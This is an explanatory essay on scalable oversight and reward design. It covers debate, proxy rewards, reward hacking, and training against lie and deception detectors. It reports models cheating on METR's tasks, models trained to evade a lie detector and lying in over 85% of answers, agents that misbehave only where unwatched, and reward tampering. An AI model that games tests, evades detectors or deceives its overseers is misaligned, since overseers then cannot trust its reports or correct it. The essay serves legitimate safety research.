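*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a way to judge plans in advance. Two agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which agent gave more information that is true and useful, and only the winner gets a reward.

In one of their examples, two agents, Alice and Bob, debate where the judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. The judge prefers Bali until Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge didn't need to think of the passport problem or its solution, because each agent had a reason to mention whatever would defeat the other.

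The full case for an answer may include an enormous number of arguments and counterarguments, but the judge hears only one line of them. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go. A novice can't tell whether a professional's move is good, but can watch two professionals play out the game from there and count the score at the end.

All this depends on their central claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. They say whether this is true in a particular setting is an empirical question.

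### Which questions can a limited judge settle?

To see what debate could achieve at best, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, the usual standard for feasible computation. This judge can reward correct answers to different classes of question, depending on the help it gets.

| The judge has | It can settle | Class | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
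| Only the question | Questions it can answer quickly itself | P | Is this number prime? |
| An answer with evidence | Questions where it can quickly check the evidence for "yes" | NP | Does this road map allow a round trip that visits every town exactly once? |
| Two debaters | Questions a computer could answer with a modest amount of memory, even if it took an exponential time | PSPACE | How many primes are there below 2¹⁰⁰? |

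If a round trip exists, one agent can show it to the judge, who only has to check that it visits every town once. There may be no short proof that a trip doesn't exist, but a second debater can help the judge assess that claim. The second debater wins by producing a trip, so its failure to do so is evidence that there isn't one.

Counting primes takes a longer debate. There are six primes below 16: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Suppose Alice says there are seven. She has to divide her total between the two halves of the range, and she claims four primes below 8 and three from 8 to 15. Bob challenges the upper half, which has only two. Alice then claims one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and Bob challenges her count for 12 to 15. After two more rounds she claims that 15 is prime, which the judge can test. If she had told the truth, Bob would have had no false claim to challenge.

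Each round halves the range, so 100 rounds are enough for all numbers below 2¹⁰⁰. The judge only has to add, subtract and test one number.

### What the theory leaves out

The judge in this theory never makes a mistake, and the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. Irving and colleagues call their complexity results analogies and don't expect real systems to solve every problem in PSPACE.

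Computing power matters most for the honest debater. Bob has to know which half of Alice's count is wrong. If he only knows that the total is wrong, he has to guess at each step, and his chance of reaching the false claim after 20 rounds may be as low as one in a million. The fastest exact method that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2ⁿᐟ² steps to count the primes below 2ⁿ, or about 10¹⁵ for n = 100.

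The original theory of debate assumed that the honest debater could simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps, and that the system involved no chance. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) design debates in which the honest side needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against an opponent that uses exponentially many. These debates also work for systems that involve chance.

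Debate also needs evidence that the judge can trust. It can't establish how a coin landed if nobody can show the judge the coin. This limitation is serious when the judge is evaluating a plan that might lead to extinction, because nobody can show the plan's outcome in advance. The debaters can cite relevant facts and past cases, but the judge still has to decide whose forecast is more plausible.

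Even a perfect judge would solve only part of the problem, because a model trained on a correct reward can still learn an unintended motive, as the agents that ignored the coin in CoinRun did. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) assesses debate and recursive reward modelling separately on whether they reward the right behaviour and on whether the trained model would come to pursue it.

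### How well does it work?

In a very simple first experiment, Irving and colleagues used a program that tries to recognise a handwritten digit from a few of its pixels. With six pixels, it was right 59.4% of the time. When two agents argued for different digits by choosing which pixels to reveal, its accuracy rose to 88.9%. The agents couldn't lie about a pixel, so this tested debate under favourable conditions.

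Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, studied weaker language models overseeing stronger ones. The models played four games: a debate, the party game Mafia, finding back doors hidden in code, and a war game. The researchers fitted curves to the results and used them to estimate how well a chain of overseers, each supervising a slightly stronger model, would do when the final system was about 400 Elo points stronger than the first overseer. A chess player with that advantage scores about 91% of the points.

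| Game | Estimated success of oversight |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Back doors in code | 10.0% |
| War game | 9.4% |

These rates are extrapolated from artificial games, and the differences between the games suggest that the rates depend heavily on the rules. But they are low, and Engels and colleagues expect them to fall further as the gap in ability grows.

An evaluator can sometimes create the right incentive even if it misses most violations. If it catches one back door in ten and never flags honest code, a penalty more than nine times the gain from an undetected back door makes honest code the better choice on average. The learner would still need many attempts to discover this, and nine of every ten back doors would go undetected in the meantime.

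### Paying for answers the judge can't check

Economists have long known how to pay a forecaster so that honest forecasts earn the most. *Rational Proofs* (Pablo Azar and Silvio Micali, 2012) uses the same idea to let a weak judge get true answers from a powerful but self-interested adviser, without an opposing adviser.

The judge asks what fraction of the numbers below 2ⁿ are prime, and the adviser reports a fraction q. The judge then picks one number at random, tests it, and pays

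$$1 - (x - q)^2,$$

where x is 1 if the number is prime and 0 otherwise. If the true fraction is p, the adviser's average pay is

$$1 - p(1-p) - (q-p)^2.$$

Only the last term depends on the report, and it is smallest when q equals p. Reporting the true fraction therefore earns the highest expected reward, even though the judge tests only one number and doesn't know the fraction. The method works for any question about how many of a very large set of candidates pass a quick test.

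The weakness is that the incentive is tiny. There are 82,025 primes below 2²⁰, which is about a million. An adviser who reports 82,026 overstates the fraction of numbers that are prime by about one millionth, and loses the square of that error, or 9 × 10⁻¹³ of the maximum payment. The maximum payment would have to be about £1.1 trillion for this mistake to cost £1. For numbers below 2¹⁰⁰, a mistake of one prime costs about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹ of the maximum payment.

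An adviser who can calculate the average pay will still report the truth, however small the gain. But a learner that relies on experience would need about 10²⁴ payments for each of the two answers below 2²⁰ to tell which is better, by the statistical standard used for the night guard. It would need so many because the random choice of number makes its pay vary so much. Testing every number in the range would take only about a million tests. As with the guard's bonus, larger payments wouldn't help.

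Bigger mistakes are easier to detect. An adviser who reports 18% when the truth is about 8% loses 0.01 on average, which a learner could detect over several thousand rewards. So this reward could teach a learner roughly how common primes are, but not whether their exact number is odd or even. Debate gives a much stronger incentive for exact answers, because a debater whose count is off by one prime loses outright if the opponent can find the error.

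### When is a proxy safe to maximise?

An evaluator that is usually right still gives the agent a proxy reward. In *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) compares the danger to King Midas's wish that everything he touches turn to gold. Midas loses his food and his daughter, though the wish would have done no harm if he had touched only stones.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give an exact definition of a safe proxy. Write J(π) for the average total of a policy π under the true reward, and Ĵ(π) for its average total under the proxy. The proxy is *hackable* if there are two policies π and π′ such that

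$$\hat J(\pi') > \hat J(\pi) \quad\text{but}\quad J(\pi') < J(\pi).$$

It is *unhackable* if no such pair exists, so that an improvement under the proxy never makes things worse.

They prove that hardly any proxy meets this standard when the agent can choose any policy, including random ones. An unhackable proxy must either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or be useless because one of the two rewards gives every policy the same total.

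For example, suppose cleaning floors is worth 3 to a robot's owner, cleaning windows 2 and doing nothing 0. The proxy assigns 3, 1 and 0, so it ranks the three options correctly. But if the robot tosses a coin each morning to decide between cleaning floors and doing nothing, it averages 1.5 under both rewards. The proxy ranks this above cleaning windows, while the owner ranks it below. This happens because the value of cleaning windows is two thirds of the way from doing nothing to cleaning floors under the true reward, but only one third of the way under the proxy. Whenever these fractions differ, the two rewards disagree about whether cleaning windows is better than cleaning floors with a probability between them and otherwise doing nothing.

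If the robot can't randomise, the same proxy is unhackable. Skalse and colleagues show that useful unhackable proxies always exist for a finite set of policies.

The definition is also strict, because ranking a single pair of policies in the wrong order makes a proxy hackable. In the example, always cleaning floors is the best policy under both rewards, so a robot that maximised the proxy perfectly would do what its owner wanted. The theorem rules out a guarantee that every improvement in the proxy reward is a real improvement. It doesn't show how often training lowers the true reward, which depends on which policies the learner reaches and how hard it optimises.

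### How optimisation magnifies errors

Leike and colleagues describe an early example from Atari games. Researchers fully trained a reward model, stopped updating it, and used it to train a new agent. As training went on, the reward model's estimate of the agent's performance rose while the agent's score in the game collapsed. Leike and colleagues suggest continuing to collect human feedback during training, so that people can correct the errors the agent finds in the reward model.

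The penalty for straying from a reference model also limits the damage. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, calculate exactly how much reward a model can gain under this penalty. If the penalty has strength β and the model π reaches the optimum, its gain in average reward over the reference model is

$$\beta\left[D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) + D(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)\right],$$

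where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The penalty itself uses only the first of these divergences.

For instance, suppose half of the reference model's answers get a reward of 1 and the other half get 0. At β = 1, the best policy gives a rewarded answer 73% of the time, which raises the average reward by 0.23 with a divergence of 0.11 from the reference model. At β = 0.25, it gives one 98% of the time, which about doubles the gain to 0.48 but increases the divergence more than fivefold, to 0.60.

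Errors in the proxy behave differently. If the evaluator overrates an answer by e, training multiplies that answer's odds by an extra factor of

$$e^{\,e/\beta}$$

where the base is the mathematical constant 2.718. Take a bad answer that appears once in 1,000 attempts and that the evaluator rates 1 point above the rest, which are all equally good. At β = 1, it appears in 0.27% of attempts after training. At β = 0.1, it appears in 96%. The loophole in the earlier example of a million policies took over in the same way.

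One remedy is to average several reward models. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove an upper limit on the expected loss from proxy errors that shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of models, so averaging 100 models cuts the limit to a tenth. The proof assumes that the models' errors average out. If people consistently overrate confident answers, 100 models trained on their judgements will also score those answers too highly.

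They also compared training methods on two tasks: summarising posts with a one-billion-parameter model and giving safe answers with a seven-billion-parameter one. Generating many answers and keeping the one with the highest reward came close to the theoretical limit. The reinforcement learning methods PPO and GRPO fell well short of it at the same divergence. These results are reward-model scores, so they don't show whether people would have liked the answers better.

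An agent may also interfere with the process that computes its reward. Leike and colleagues call this *reward tampering*. They mention that a player of Super Mario World can run arbitrary code from inside the game, so an agent could in theory give itself any score. In the discussion under *Reward Is Not Enough*, Byrnes argues that an agent can't learn from reward that seizing the reward signal is bad, since this brings very high reward by definition. An evaluator could still penalise attempts before they succeed, but only if it recognised them.

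### Looking for errors where they are

More human feedback can correct a proxy, but most of it may be about cases the evaluator already gets right. In the working paper *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, Gaikwad (2025) asks how much feedback is needed when the evaluator is wrong in only a fraction α of cases.

In the paper's model, there are two possible versions of what the designer wants, which differ only in these hard cases. Each comparison in a hard case leans towards one version with probability ½ + ε or ½ − ε, depending on which is true, and comparisons elsewhere carry no information about it. After n cases, the expected loss in the worse of the two situations is at least

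$$\frac{\gamma}{4}\,e^{-n\alpha\kappa}, \qquad \kappa = 4\varepsilon\,\operatorname{artanh}(2\varepsilon),$$

where γ is the loss from acting on the wrong version. If 1% of cases are hard and ε is 0.1, this limit doesn't fall to 1% of γ until the learner has seen about 4,000 cases.

The designer can avoid this problem by asking only about the hard cases. If something can flag them reliably, a majority vote over about 230 comparisons reduces the expected loss to 1% of γ. The designer would have to screen about 23,000 cases to find that many hard ones, but screening may be much cheaper than paying people for comparisons. By the same calculation, a designer who couldn't recognise the hard cases and pooled all the comparisons would need about 2.3 million comparisons.

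Gaikwad's description of the feedback has a problem. It says the feedback favours the better answer 60% of the time in one situation and the worse answer 60% of the time in the other. But the better answer in one situation is the worse answer in the other, so the feedback would favour the same answer 60% of the time in both, and no number of comparisons could distinguish the two situations. The formula for the solution therefore fits an evaluator whose judgements are noisy but usually right. If the evaluator is consistently wrong, the designer has to send the flagged cases to a different evaluator.

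### Turning opinions into one number

Some errors remain even if everyone judges honestly. Suppose Ann ranks three answers A, B, C, Ben ranks them B, C, A, and Cal ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority preferences form a cycle even though each person's ranking is consistent.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) shows that no reward function can fit such a circle. In the usual method, a 2:1 majority for A over B means that A's reward should exceed B's by ln 2, or about 0.69, and the same applies to B over C and C over A. The three differences should therefore add up to 2.08, but for any reward function they add up to 0. The best fit gives all three answers the same reward and predicts a tie for every pair.

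A reward model that treated A and C as the same wouldn't detect the circle, because the majorities for A over B and for B over C would cancel out. Dong and colleagues show that the error in any reward model is the sum of the information it loses by treating different answers as the same and the conflict that remains among the answers it can tell apart. Reward models that make finer distinctions lose less information but may expose more conflict. In tests on people's ratings of jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. A more detailed model could do at least as well by ignoring the extra detail, so the conflict alone can't explain this result, and limits in how the models learn must play a part.

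Comparisons also leave out how strongly people prefer one answer to another. In an example with three prompts from *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, by Whitfill and Slocum (2025), model A corrects a dangerous medical error in one answer, which is worth 100, while model B improves the style of the other two answers, which is worth 0.2 each. B wins two of the three comparisons, although A is far more valuable. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method that uses only such comparisons can always choose the best available model.

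Their solution is to ask people how much they would pay for the better answer. Training on enough of these amounts, covering every pair of answers to every prompt, would always find the best model. Five people gave amounts for more than 25,000 pairs of answers. They said this took 6% to 10% longer than choosing the better answer. A model trained on the amounts predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices. The comparison favours the first model, because it was trained on the kind of number it had to predict. Nobody had to pay anything, so the amounts may not reflect what the improvements were worth to them.

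### A test that a current model gamed

Evaluators still struggle with agents that find a way round the task. In June 2026, METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR reports a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some of the tasks, so its time horizon depended on how METR scored the cheating. The estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR didn't consider its figures robust.

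METR tested a finished model, so these figures don't show how much cheating OpenAI had rewarded in training. But a developer who trained on the same tasks would have to decide how to score each attempt, and the higher figure is what the model would appear to achieve if the evaluator accepted the cheating. METR could calculate the lower figure only because it had noticed the cheating, and any cheating it missed would count as success in both figures.

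## Can reward be tied to what the agent thinks?

In Byrnes's third approach to teaching "don't kill all humans", the designer finds the concept "I will kill all humans" in the agent's own model of the world and marks it as very bad. The agent already estimates where its plans will lead, so it judges them itself, and no separate evaluator has to follow them.

Byrnes based the idea on people who come to want something abstract, such as getting out of debt. They don't need a payment each time they cook at home instead of eating out. They can work out which choices bring the goal closer, and those choices become attractive before they have saved any money.

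In a comment under *Reward Is Not Enough*, Byrnes describes an agent that learns to predict its reward and judges plans by that prediction. Marking a concept would add a term for it to each plan's score. Suppose the marked concept is extinction, and the agent subtracts 1,000 times the probability that a plan leads to it. A plan with a predicted reward of 10 and a 2% risk of extinction is then worth 10 − 20 = −10, so the agent prefers a safe plan worth 6 without having to experience the catastrophe first.

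For this approach to work, the agent must have the concept, which Byrnes thought was a reasonable assumption after some training. The designer must also be able to find the concept in a huge, opaque learned model. Byrnes thought very good *interpretability* techniques (methods for working out what is going on inside a trained network) might make this possible, but they did not exist in 2021.

Timing is also a problem. *Reward Is Not Enough* points out that an agent learning about the world from scratch starts with no concept of a person, so the designer has nothing to mark. Later, the agent may be clever enough to undermine the designer's tools. The designer has to act between those two points, and Byrnes suggests lengthening this period by teaching the agent the relevant concepts early and self-awareness late.

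### Lying and getting caught lying

Byrnes turned these concerns into a research programme in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025). The reward function is a tiny part of an agent's code but has an enormous effect. If the board-game program AlphaZero got +1 for losing and −1 for winning, it would become extremely good at losing. Yet Byrnes writes that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning probably spends a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how to maximise it.

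He gives one example of why the choice is hard. A penalty for lying is the same as a penalty for getting caught lying, because the reward function can respond only to the lies it detects. Yet the first seems like a good idea and the second seems like a bad one.

The companion post, *Reward Function Design* (2025), calls a reward *behaviourist* if it depends only on what the agent visibly does and on the state of the world. Byrnes says almost every reward function in the literature is behaviourist, and he expects all behaviourist rewards eventually to produce ruthless agents. In his account, the agent breaks a small rule without being caught and gains something by it. Training strengthens the habit, which grows until the agent is ready to copy itself onto the internet and gather power there.

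The argument assumes that the agent can tell when it is being watched. Suppose it gains 1 each time it gets away with breaking a rule and loses 20 when a camera catches it, and cameras cover one room in ten. If it breaks rules in random rooms, it loses 1.1 per violation on average, so it learns to behave. If it can recognise the rooms with cameras, it can break rules only in the others and gain 1 each time. More capable agents should be better at recognising when they are watched, which is why Byrnes is much more worried about AGI than about current systems. He applies the argument to language models only if their abilities come to depend mainly on reinforcement learning. He thinks they now behave decently largely because they learned to imitate human text.

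He cites human compassion as evidence that a different kind of reward can exist. He imagines an all-powerful being who offers his spouse a bubble tea if he presses a button that destroys a distant planet of happy aliens. He would refuse, even though nobody would ever find out. He says this is because the thought of their suffering is itself unpleasant, so his brain's reward function responds to what he believes as well as to what he sees.

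This raises the problem Byrnes had with the bird, where he saw no way for genes to find a particular thought in a brain. He first considers a simpler case, the fear of spiders. Genes can build a detector for a large spider in view, but not for the belief that one is nearby. If people felt bad only when they saw a spider, they would learn to close their eyes. He proposes that the brain also learns to predict the detector's response from a person's thoughts, and that this prediction triggers its own penalty.

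Compassion would work in a similar way. Built-in detectors respond to faces, voices and touch, and a learned predictor comes to respond to the thoughts that accompany them. The predictor learns only while other people are present, so it doesn't unlearn its response to the thought of an absent friend in trouble.

If Byrnes is right, a crude detector can locate an abstract concept by supplying examples of it. But he calls his account a sketch and says it needs much more experimental data. He also acknowledges that neuroscientists disagree about whether the brain does reinforcement learning, partly because they define the term differently. Compassion exists, so some learning process produces it, but it fails often enough that copying it faithfully into a powerful AGI might not make the AGI safe.

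### Rewards from experience

Silver and Sutton's chapter *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) makes a competing proposal. According to Amii's *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025), they expect AI systems to move beyond human data and learn from their own interactions with the world. Byrnes's *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* quotes their plan for the rewards.

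The rewards would come from measurements such as profits, exam results and energy use. A neural network would choose and combine the measurements that suit the user's goal. For "improve my fitness", it might use heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. The user would also say how satisfied they were, and the network would adjust the combination. The agent could then learn a lot from a small amount of human feedback.

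In a podcast, Silver applied this to the story of an AI that covers the world in paperclips because someone asked for as many as possible. He said an agent that responded to people's distress would change course as soon as the paperclips started to upset them. He added that making this safe would take an enormous amount of research.

Byrnes replies that an agent could raise the step count by strapping the user's fitness tracker to a paint shaker, or by forcing the user to exercise. If the reward also counts satisfaction, the agent could force the user to give good feedback. He calls a reward with 100 adjustable weights, on things like the user's body mass index and the company's profits, "a 100-dimensional snake pit", because adjusting the weights doesn't help if all the available combinations are dangerous.

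Byrnes supports this with examples but has no proof that every combination is dangerous. Many are harmless in a weak agent. A fitness app that can only send reminders can't reach the tracker, and if its reminders become annoying, the user can complain and the developer can change the reward. Byrnes accepts that such correction works today. His objection applies to an agent that can control both the measurements and the complaints. Adding more measurements doesn't answer this objection, because they would all be behaviourist too.

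He thinks some reward function and training environment would probably produce a capable and compassionate agent, but he is open to the possibility that none exists, or that nobody could put it into practice. His view on whether one exists is again close to Zuo's.

### Why use a reward at all?

A reader of *Reward Function Design* recommended some work on goals that would leave an agent useful but willing to be shut down. Byrnes answered that describing a good motive is different from designing a reward function. A reward function has to be code that runs, whereas motives are usually described in words, or in mathematics that doesn't specify which part of a learned model represents a person or an off switch. And if someone could express the right motive perfectly in code, they wouldn't need a reward, because they could delete the reinforcement learning and put the motive straight into the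 part of the agent that chooses plans.

The same post includes a design of this kind. An agent that makes paperclips gives each plan two scores, one for how well it matches "there will be lots of paperclips" and one for "the humans will remain in control". Suppose one plan scores 0.9 and 0.2, and another scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the agent averages the scores, it chooses the second plan, which averages 0.75 while the first averages 0.55. The concept of humans remaining in control has to apply to the whole plan. If it applied only to the final outcome, the agent could take control away from people and give it back at the end.

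The objection is a good one for an agent with a separate planner and an accurate model of the world. But an exact goal doesn't specify how to reach it. A chess program has a perfect definition of checkmate and still benefits from reinforcement learning, because it can't search every line of play to the end and has to learn which positions are promising. A language model also has no obvious separate planner where developers could insert a motive, so they have to change the model through training.

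In practice, the designer's version of the motive will be imperfect, and moving it from the reward function to the planner doesn't correct its errors. A planner that searches for plans matching "the humans will remain in control" may find one that matches the designer's version of the concept but leaves people with no real control.

### Training against a detector

The most obvious way to reward thoughts is to build a detector for bad ones and penalise the agent when it finds any. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, warned in 2022 that this partly selects for bad thoughts that are harder to detect. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called it "the Most Forbidden Technique" in 2025, because it also makes the detector unreliable, and developers need the detector to find out what a model is doing. Penalising a model's stated reasoning can likewise teach it to hide that reasoning.

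*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026) defends research on training with model internals, while acknowledging the fear that such training would break safety tools.

Byrnes quotes both warnings in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) and agrees with them about language models. He thinks brains avoid the most direct version of the problem because they store beliefs and desires separately. The brain updates beliefs based on whether predictions come true, and desires based on reward. If a detector reads the beliefs and affects only the reward, training can't directly change the beliefs so that the detector misses them.

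A week later he added a correction. Suppose the agent already has two deceptive plans, and only one of them sets off the detector. If the agent happens to try the other, the reward will make it use that plan more often. Separating beliefs from desires therefore stops training from directly creating thoughts that escape the detector, but not from favouring those that already exist. He also thinks something similar happens in people, who can understand a situation without having the usual feelings about it.

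One reader suggested imitating the brain by letting these rewards change only the parts of a network that hold its desires. As the reader said, nobody knows whether a language model has such parts.

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested what happens when a lie detector influences the reward. They built 65,000 examples, each with a true and a false answer. In one example, the finance chief of an entertainment company asks the company's AI assistant whether anything unusual has happened. The assistant's records show that it recommended unsuitable content to children, which the true answer admits and the false answer denies.

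The detector was a simple statistical model that read the internal activity of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers trained it on 5% of the examples, which were correctly labelled. They then simulated judges who prefer a convincing lie to the truth unless the detector exposes it. A true answer scored 1, an undetected lie 2 and a detected lie −1. These scores determined which answer a judge was likely to prefer, and the researchers used those preferences to train the language model.

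If lies were caught at random, honesty would pay as long as the detector caught more than a third of them, because the average score for lying is

$$2(1-q) - q = 2 - 3q,$$

where q is the fraction caught, and this falls below 1 when q is above 1/3. The detector caught between about 35% and 99.8% of lies, depending on how many false alarms the researchers allowed. Yet some models trained with GRPO, which learn from their own attempts, ended up lying in over 85% of their answers. They had found lies that the detector missed. The average detection rate can't protect against a learner that can choose which lies to tell.

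GRPO produced honest models if the detector caught enough lies or the penalty for diverging from the reference model was strong enough. Another method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), learns from a fixed set of answers, so the model has little chance to discover new kinds of lie. DPO kept the deception rate below 25% with realistic detectors.

So an agent penalized for getting caught lying doesn't always learn to lie undetected, though Byrnes expects AGI to. But these models were small and had already been trained to be honest. Two of the remedies also work by limiting how far the model can explore, which limits what it can learn to do well.

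This experiment rewarded deception directly. In *The Obfuscation Atlas*, Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026) used a coding environment where models learned to cheat without such a direct reward, and found that training against a deception detector could still teach the models to evade it.

### Rewards from a model's own features

The detector can also detect things other than misbehaviour. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used *probes* to reward Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT for correcting its own factual mistakes. Probes are small classifiers that estimate from a network's internal activity whether some concept applies.

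A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, first checked Gemma's claims with web searches. The researchers trained one probe to find factual claims and another to estimate whether each was false. When the second probe flagged a claim, Gemma could keep it, withdraw it or correct it. Two more probes judged withdrawals and corrections, and their scores supplied the main part of the reward. This cost about $3,800 in computing over the first 300 training steps, compared with an estimated $344,000 for using Gemini as the judge throughout.

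The complete system produced 58% fewer false claims than the original model, though it also made about 7% fewer claims overall. Only 10 of the 58 percentage points came from the trained model making fewer mistakes in the first place. Another 13 came from the corrections themselves, and 35 came from inserting the corrections while the model was still writing, which made the rest of its answer more accurate. The probes caught only 56% of the false claims, and the model failed to deal properly with 42% of those.

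Gemma's internal activity held information that its written ratings didn't capture. The researchers generated 256 responses to each flagged claim and used either the probes or Gemma's own written ratings to pick the best. The probes' choices succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often than the ratings' choices.

Prasad and colleagues found no sign that the model had learned to fool the probes, though they say this might change with more training. To reduce the risk, they ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model as it read the trained model's text, so training couldn't alter the activity that the probes measured.

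This precaution also means that the reward wasn't based on the trained model's thoughts. The frozen copy's activity depends only on the text, so two models that wrote the same words for different reasons would get the same reward. By Byrnes's definition, this reward is behaviourist, even though it is computed from a network's internal features. Cundy and Gleave's experiment has the same limitation, because their detector also used the original model.

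Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, tried to stop training from teaching unwanted concepts. If r is the original reward and s measures how strongly an answer expresses the concept, they replace the reward with

$$r' = r - \lambda s,$$

where λ sets the size of the correction. Suppose two answers are equally helpful, but judges give the one with bold text 1.5 and the plain one 1. With a penalty strength β of 0.1 for straying from the reference model, this difference makes the bold answer e⁵ ≈ 148 times more likely relative to the plain one. If s is 1 for bold text and 0 otherwise, λ = 0.5 removes the advantage. λ = 1 would overshoot and teach the model to avoid bold text even where it is useful.

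They also *steered* the model during training, which means pushing its internal activity in the direction that represents a concept. For example, if steering already makes the model cheerful, the model doesn't need to learn cheerfulness from training, and the trait should largely disappear when the steering stops. Inoculation prompts work on the same principle. A related technique, CAFT, removes the concept from the model's internal activity during training.

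To test these methods, the researchers altered 5% of the training data for Llama-3.1-8B to teach traits such as formality, overconfidence and a habit of mentioning goblins. After training, half of the answers to one set of test questions mentioned goblins. Steering, inoculation prompts and correcting the reward all greatly reduced most of the traits. Removing the parts of the text that expressed a trait was less reliable for broad traits like overconfidence, but it was among the best methods against excessive formatting, which is easy to locate in a text. The results for formatting depended heavily on the tool used to measure the concept.

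Their tools can also show a designer, before training starts, what a model will learn from a set of preferences. Bhalla and colleagues looked for groups of internal features that were more active in the preferred answers than in the rejected ones. These differences predicted how the trained model's features would change, with an R² of 0.9 across the whole dataset (1 is perfect) and 0.58 for particular kinds of question. Using this method, they found that a widely used public dataset rewarded compliance with some unsafe requests, and the model trained on it did become less safe.

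Both teams work at Goodfire, which has an interest in the approach. Goodfire argues for *intentional design*, in which developers steer a model while it trains instead of checking the result afterwards.

### What better tools have answered

Byrnes assumed that the concept would be present, which looks right for many everyday concepts. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work in which a simple probe predicted whether a model's answer would be correct before the model gave it. Timing is also less of a problem with language models, because they learn about people, truth and harm from text before most of their reinforcement learning begins. A designer can look for these concepts before training the model to pursue goals.

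His doubt about locating the concept no longer holds in general, because researchers can find a usable signal for lying, factual error or formality if they have enough labelled examples. For the thought "I will kill all humans", they would have to invent the examples. A probe trained on stories and hypothetical questions might respond to the topic of extinction and miss a real plan that the agent describes to itself in technical terms. Nobody could test the probe on a real case beforehand.

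False alarms are also a problem when the event is rare. Cundy and Gleave cite detectors that catch 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. If one plan in a million would lead to extinction, a detector that accurate would flag about 10,000 harmless plans for each dangerous one. A penalty large enough to rule out the dangerous plan would also rule out the harmless plans that were flagged. Reducing false alarms makes the detector miss more lies, and the lie detector in the experiment caught only about 35% of lies when set to avoid false alarms entirely.

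Finding a concept also doesn't make the agent care about it. The experiments measured what the models wrote, and a model that wants to tell the truth can write the same answers as one that wants to satisfy a probe. If reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, as *Reward is not the optimization target* argues, rewarding a detector's output could strengthen either motive. Marking the concept directly inside a planner would avoid this ambiguity, but none of these experiments did that. Steering comes closest, but changing what a model tends to write doesn't show that the model uses the concept to judge its plans.

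Byrnes's doubt about whether the tools would keep working on a capable agent also remains unresolved. Developers can protect a detector by running it on a frozen model, but then it reads only the agent's outputs. If it reads the agent directly, training may teach the agent to evade it. Byrnes proposes a solution but says it may not be viable. It depends on separating beliefs from desires, which nobody has shown how to do in a language model.
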